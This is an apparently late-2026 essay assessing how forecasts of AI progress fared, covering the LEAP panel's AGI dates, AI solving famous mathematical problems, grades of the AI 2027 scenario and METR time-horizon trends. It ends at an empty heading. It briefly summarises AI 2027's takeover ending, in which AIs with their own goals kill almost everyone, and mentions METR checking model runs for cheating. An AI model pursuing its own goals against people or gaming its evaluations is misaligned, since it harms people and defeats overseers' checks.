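The other error is to treat every percentage point as the same amount of progress. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. This is nearly right on the log-odds scale, where the step from 2% to 4% is equal to one from 10% to about 18%. The doubling rule fails at higher scores, where the same step goes from 50% to only 67%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will therefore not foresee how quickly scores will rise through the middle of the range.

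### Why is the median date for AGI still so late?

In the survey that ran into May 2026, the median LEAP expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. By then, models had overtaken the panel's forecasts for hard programming problems and were well ahead of the forecast pace on FrontierMath. The survey repeated only one earlier question, so it cannot show whether the panel had changed its AGI dates in response.

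Panellists were asked twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies, where level 7 is the technology of a decade, level 8 of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 of a millennium, such as agriculture. Those who answered both times responded slightly to events, with the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

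The wording of the AGI question explains some of the gap. It asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the first qualifying system appears. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had earlier revised its launch report after a critic found an error in how it framed a question about the panel's future opinions. But a delay in recognising AGI is unlikely to last decades, and the question also makes the forecast dates earlier by assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Counting the other 20% would push the experts' median to around 2057.

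LEAP's demanding definition probably matters more. It covers desk work in every occupation, whereas FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro test well-defined problems with checkable answers. Someone can expect rapid progress on such problems and still think that AI will take decades to learn most jobs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how much can be learned from benchmark scores about how close AGI is.

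But most people do not fully separate the question of how high benchmark scores will go from the question of when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others. For forecasters like these, scores far above their expectations should be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

How much a year of fast progress shortens a forecaster's AGI timeline depends on whether they expect the pace to last. Suppose someone thinks AGI is 24 years away, and the next year brings two years' worth of progress. If progress then returns to its old speed, AGI arrives one year early. If it continues at double speed, the remaining 22 years' worth takes 11 years, and AGI arrives 12 years early. A forecaster who treats each surprise as a one-off can therefore be surprised repeatedly and barely change a distant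 date.

The experts' other answers suggest that many of them think this way. They gave a model an even chance of reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and if it doubled every seven months, its long-run average, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. So the median expert expected progress to slow below even that rate, and part of the 2050 date may come from the same habit that made the near-term forecasts too low.

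This explanation fits the superforecasters less well. They expected the eight-hour horizon by 2028, close to the long-run trend, and still put AGI nearly two decades later. Their AGI date must depend mainly on how much harder they think it is to do every desk job than to complete an eight-hour software task. The survey closed a month before Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath, and before AI systems began to settle open mathematical problems in large numbers.

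## Why did so few people foresee the results in mathematics?

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer, which Todd includes in his scorecard, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026, and AI systems solved two more before the end of November.

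LEAP's experts were more optimistic. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The news site Aigazine puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%, which is about 4% a year. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027.

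### What AI solved in 2026

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

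In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. This is a narrower achievement than understanding turbulence, as a post on the blog collection Planet Musings points out.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Few experts believe that P = NP.

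On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a simple estimate by not much more than the square root of x. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. It comes with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

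Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the still-open P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is defined much like the determinant. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in the size of the matrix, but no polynomial number is enough for the permanent.

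In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four. The paper's list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which measures attention more than difficulty. The labs presumably aimed at famous problems, so the share of problems resolved across all of mathematics must be much lower.

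djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, although the results in May and July were both disproofs. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372).

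### The historical pace

Forecasters had good reason to expect slow progress. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that mathematicians settle half of them within a century. If each of the six remaining Millennium problems had that half-life, the chance of at least one solution would be:

in one year: 1 − 2^(−6/100) = 4%

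in five years: 1 − 2^(−30/100) = 19%

The Millennium problems' own history fits this rate. Over 25 years, seven such problems should have produced about 1.1 solutions, and mathematicians found one.

These figures almost match LEAP's 20% by 2030. There is no evidence that the panellists did this calculation, but they could have reached their forecast by assuming that AI would help with whatever mathematicians solved without making them any faster. At the historical rate, mathematicians would solve about two problems from a list of 100 notable ones every three years. djbinder's count of 32 in six months is roughly 90 times that rate.

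The latest evidence wasn't much help either. In a podcast with Epoch AI in early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said Olympiad gold was a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve. In August The Decoder reported that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems. That month, weeks before OpenAI solved one of the Millennium problems, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that AI had solved three of the collection's 50 problems and noted that OpenAI had already tried the Millennium problems without success.

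Some people did better. LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore or dismiss such statements. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved 20 months after his statement. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct forecast in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" at the time.

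### Hard exercises and new ideas

Todd gives two reasons for his own error. He didn't expect models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many people shared the second belief, and it was reasonable, because anyone attempting an exercise knows that it has a solution and that someone has found it with existing methods.

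In the event there was hardly any gap. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture a month before Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath.

This could mean that AI became original sooner than expected, or that famous problems need less originality than people thought. There is evidence for both. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, found that its proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction. But many of the other proofs combine existing techniques. Leech and colleagues note that one October paper, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson's first impression of the VP ≠ VNP proofs was that they end with diagonalization, one of the oldest tricks in the field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer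 describes finding one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems with almost nothing in common.

No mathematician knows every field well enough to notice all the connections between them, while a model has been trained on most of the literature. If many old problems only required combining known methods from distant fields, forecasters misjudged mathematics as much as they misjudged AI.

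Specialists also had trouble judging how hard problems were, and therefore when AI would solve them. The October paper on the zeta function proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a result Tim Santens had considered "complete science fiction". In late November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size, is 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had expected proving any exponent above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

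### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics suits the way labs now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Because no person has to mark the attempts, a lab can repeat this millions of times.

The problems don't even need known solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists open problems for which a program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody knew of one when Epoch AI chose the problem, but a computer can test a candidate in a moment.

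The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had seen little of this, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only three months earlier. Todd and the LEAP panel answered later, so they had less excuse. Labs publish few details of their training, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from training on problems with checkable answers and how much from larger models or longer reasoning.

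Checking also helps after training, because a lab can afford to try many problems and fail at most of them. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost about the same, the whole attempt cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter quotes a figure from OpenAI of about $2,000 in total for ten results the company published in August. Forecasters who pictured one machine working on one great problem overlooked the possibility of trying thousands of problems and solving a small share.

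### The wording of the questions

Some forecasts look worse than they were because the questions set different conditions. LEAP's question counts substantial help from AI, so Alpöge's work with Claude clearly qualifies. A question on Metaculus (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median among its 17 forecasters was still December 2035. That could still be a reasonable forecast of when both conditions will be met, since human referees may need years to check a proof of 250,000 pages.

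Forecasts also depend on the answer options, because people tend to spread their probability over whatever options they see. In Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a copy of a play-money market from July 2025, traders gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029, and the next option covered 20 years. In Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a copy of a nearly identical market, every option covered five or six years, and traders gave 2025 to 2029 only 31%. The copies may date from different months, which could explain some of the difference. Even 31% was well above LEAP's 20%.

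AI Impacts' median has a similar weakness. In the group's earlier surveys, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve judgment. The wording of the question also matters. In the 2023 survey, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the predicted wait for machines that could do every task. But if a similar effect had doubled the predicted wait in the 2024 forecast for mathematics, the corrected median would still be about 2039, so wording can explain only part of the 28-year error.

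### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to other work

Lean lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several results without one had failed. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release had a complete certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

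Past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the October result on the zeta function, that statement is nine lines long. Nobody could define a good school or a sensible merger that briefly. In most work, deciding what counts as success is part of the job, and the outcome may take years to appear.

A success rate of 9% is also much less useful without a checker. If a model wrote 4,000 business plans for a company and 372 were good, the company would have no quick way to find them. In medicine or law, the failures would harm people.

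The same contrast appears within mathematics. The model's proof in the Unique Games paper was correct, but Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. Training that rewards what a program can check would have this effect, although OpenAI may not have tried to make the papers readable.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that the explanation is the part that matters. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and reused it. On this view, hundreds of unread proofs are a kind of pollution, because they use up the limited attention mathematicians have for telling good work from bad. Aaronson agrees that human understanding is important but expects mathematicians to find many uses for the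 new ideas once they have absorbed them. The theorems are no less true for any of this, but solving problems is only one part of a mathematician's work, and the easiest part to automate.

Experts can sometimes check a model's work themselves. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose argument they verified and simplified by hand. This worked because, as specialists, they could tell whether the argument was right. Expert review would be a weaker test in fields where experts often disagree about what is right, such as strategy or policy. Models also still do much worse on ordinary paid work than on mathematics.

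Programming is closer to mathematics than management or teaching is, because programs can test other programs. The 2026 results in mathematics are therefore a stronger reason to expect rapid progress in programming than in those two fields.

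## How did the boldest predictions fare?

A few people predicted faster progress than the labs delivered. The most detailed of their forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-founded AI Digest, published it with three co-writers in April 2025.

In the scenario, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and later steals OpenBrain's best model. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and keeps control, partly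 by luck. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team had tried and failed to write a realistic happy ending that relied less on luck.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is the time the scenario took to reach a given level divided by the time reality took. OpenAI's valuation shows how this works. It was $300 billion when they published and $500 billion in October 2025, about six months later. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, two to three months after publication:

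2 / 6 = 0.33

3 / 6 = 0.50

The multiplier is therefore between 0.33 and 0.50, depending on the exact dates. Lifland put it at 0.44 in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. To stop these from dominating the result, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers within each category before combining the categories. Depending on the method, this gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which they summarised as about 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have made their predictions look more accurate, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping them by category was reasonable because the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute.

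Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at first, and the gap has since widened. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. That was already more than the $55 billion the scenario predicts for the end of the year.

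The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5% and was still below 85% at the end of the year. The prediction for OSWorld, the test of everyday computer tasks, was closer. According to a comment quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, the prediction was 65% for mid-2025, and the record reached 60% in early August.

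The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software, which drives the scenario's events from 2027 onwards. The score is low partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo decided after publication that AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought. By their new estimates, the speed-up took until the end of 2025 to reach roughly the level they had originally assumed as the starting point. Kokotajlo argued on Second Thoughts that it had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower base. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so both the base and the growth are educated guesses.

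Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path to the scenario's dates in the team's April 2025 model. But the team had also published a graph with a much steeper curve, based on a simplified calculation instead of the model, and the time horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. Readers who relied on the graph had good reason to think progress was falling behind, although it was on schedule according to the model.

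In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its projections. Valuations had caught up with the predictions, at least by the prices investors paid in private share trades. The group had also changed its method. Dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the missed one for SWE-bench, would tend to raise the estimate. But the group also dropped the 2025 predictions about compute, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear.

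Some of the scenario's political predictions have not come true. China does not appear to have merged its AI companies into one national project. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was predicting that public concern would rise, because the survey it chose to track showed no increase. The race among American labs is also closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

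A pace multiplier can be turned into a date. The scenario's final sprint, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication:

at 65% of the pace: 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

at 75% of the pace: 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, or August 2027

These dates are based on the pace staying the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate for the start of the sprint to mid-2028.

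A bigger problem is that the grades cover only the easier part of the forecast. For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended existing trends. For 2027, they had to guess how fast AI would improve once it was doing much of the research, and they thought progress could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. As one reader of Second Thoughts objected, accurate predictions about the years before an intelligence explosion are not evidence that one will happen.

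### The most likely year and the median year

When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities. If someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and the rest later, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

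Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team started writing and 2028 by the time they published. Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Their co-writer Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought events would probably move more slowly.

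The writers look better when judged by their median forecasts. In the scenario, AI overtakes top experts in the second half of 2027, 27 to 33 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, 39 months after publication, which implied 70% to 85% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median implied about 35% to 45%. So far, progress has been about as fast as Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected, unless Lifland's later date depended on a slowdown that is still to come.

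News coverage often missed this distinction. In January 2026 the Guardian and other outlets correctly reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. But AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that the outlets compared the old most likely year with a new median, and attributed model results to him that were based on Lifland's assumptions.

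### How the authors' own dates moved

The project's main milestone is now the Automated Coder, the point at which a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By AGI it means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median dates were:

| Forecast made | Coding, Kokotajlo | Coding, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
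|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's first coding date is for a slightly more demanding milestone. He deliberately set it later than the team's model suggested, and he was right to distrust the model. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, he and Kokotajlo acknowledge errors found by two outside critics, whom they paid $500 each. Correcting these errors moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of full coding automation by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

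The December 2025 move to later dates also came mainly from changes to the model. With Lifland's assumptions, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation five years later than the old model did. About two of those years come from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model left out how research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Slower growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and so does accounting for the compute that experiments need. Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons, add the last year. Slower measured progress than expected accounts for only about seven months of the five years.

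New evidence played a larger part in the April 2026 update. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These results continued the faster growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also reached an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

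Part of Kokotajlo's revision rested on judgment, though. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so the lower requirement could account for up to a third of his date's 18-month shift.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project had added two methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20:

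doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2

time needed = 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028. The other methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views. The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In November the forecasters shortened their forecasts much more sharply.

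### Predictions by lab leaders

Elon Musk made the boldest predictions and has the worst record. In late 2024, he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*. That didn't happen, and by September 2025 he expected it in 2026, Fortune (2025) reported. A predicted date that stays about a year away is little help in estimating when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's median forecast, by contrast, stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, so the date came two years closer before he changed it.

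In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). The article judged that the first part had not come true by September 2025. The prediction, as reported, does not specify whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but that is a small part of the world's software.

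At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would take over most software engineers' work within six to twelve months, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. The twelve months end in January 2027. At Davos a year earlier, he had predicted more broadly that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The deadline for that prediction is the end of 2027.

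Sam Altman has been more cautious. In January 2025 he wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and change what companies produce, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). This was roughly right for programming, where Claude Code was earning an annualised $500 million by September, but premature for general assistants that operate a computer, which struggled to find users that year. In September 2025 he said that models developed as soon as 2026 could be "quite surprising". The results in mathematics were surprising, but the prediction was so vague that it was almost certain to come true.

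Todd's rule of thumb is that what lab leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18. That is 33% to 100% of the predicted pace, the measure used to grade AI 2027. AI 2027 fits the rule, since at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, six months of predicted progress takes about seven to nine. Amodei's prediction about code also fits if he meant code at the labs, because 18 months from March 2025 ends in September 2026, but it probably doesn't fit if he meant software in general.

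The rule is much less useful for long-range predictions. Amodei allowed up to three years when he predicted that AI would be better than almost everyone by 2027. Tripling that would move the deadline to the end of 2033, by which time even some sceptics expect AGI.

Vague terms make long-range predictions even harder to score. An AI that solves problems no mathematician could is already smarter than any human in one sense, so Musk could claim that his prediction for 2026 came true, though most people would disagree. The review *2025 in AI predictions* argues that forecasters need precise tests because "AGI" is becoming a less useful term. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define a precise test for Anthropic's official forecast, and gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027. It gives Anthropic some credit for making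 a prediction, but says it would have been better to also predict intermediate steps that people could check sooner.

Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers regarded lab leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin. The leaders' need to raise money is a good reason to expect their dates to be too early, and several were, but it can't be used to estimate by how much. Someone who dismissed the predictions as sales talk in early 2025 would have been more wrong about programming than someone who believed them and added a year.

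## Is progress speeding up, or only running ahead of forecasts?

AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time labs began releasing reasoning models. Since then it has continued at roughly the new pace, with no clear second acceleration. Many of the surprises of 2026 therefore arose because forecasters still assumed something closer to the old pace. The evidence comes mainly from METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's tests of several capability measures, and both are strongest for programming and mathematics.

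### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs a model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

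probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon, h, is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.84. The model's predicted chance of success is then 91% on a one-hour task and 24% on a 64-hour task.

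A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The professionals have no more background than the model, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

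### How quickly horizons have grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would complete it. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Later that year, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had doubled every 135 days during 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with more tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

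A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR's graph, 2026 | 2024 to 2026 | about 105 days | 11 times |

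METR's trends in time horizons are much steeper when they leave out the older models. If horizons had grown at one steady rate, the doubling time would be about the same whichever year the trend started from.

The exact rate of progress is less certain than the change in it, because small differences in doubling time become large differences in yearly growth. For models since 2024, METR's old set of 170 tasks gives a doubling time of 109 days, or tenfold growth a year, while the new set of 228 gives 89 days, or seventeenfold growth. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

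Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times would then understate the difficulty of the long tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

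A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

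This could explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in late 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025, so the best models crossed the easy stretch between those dates. It can't explain the rapid growth since then, because Fithian found that difficulty above 30 minutes rises almost as METR assumes.

### Why METR is running out of tasks

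METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length, and it has few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the longest task at about 30 hours, so the top of the interval is well beyond any task METR could have given the model.

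Longer tasks take a lot of work to add. Timing three experts on one 40-hour task requires 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts may fail. The task must also have a result that a program can score, which is harder to arrange for a week's work than for an hour's. METR does not publish a horizon at 99% reliability because that would require a great many short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

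In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The trend appears to have continued on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in April would reach about 42 hours by mid-September, when Astra was already OpenAI's top model. That is close to a working week, which is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because 16 hours was a minimum and the tasks have changed.

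The open-ended tasks test judgment that matters in AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR still rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than being useful to METR. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

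Ratings like these can show that models are improving, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Nobody knows whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a larger step than the one before it, so the ratings can't show whether judgment is improving faster than it used to. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. As AI gets better at work that a program can score, METR will increasingly depend on measures that cannot show acceleration.

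### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

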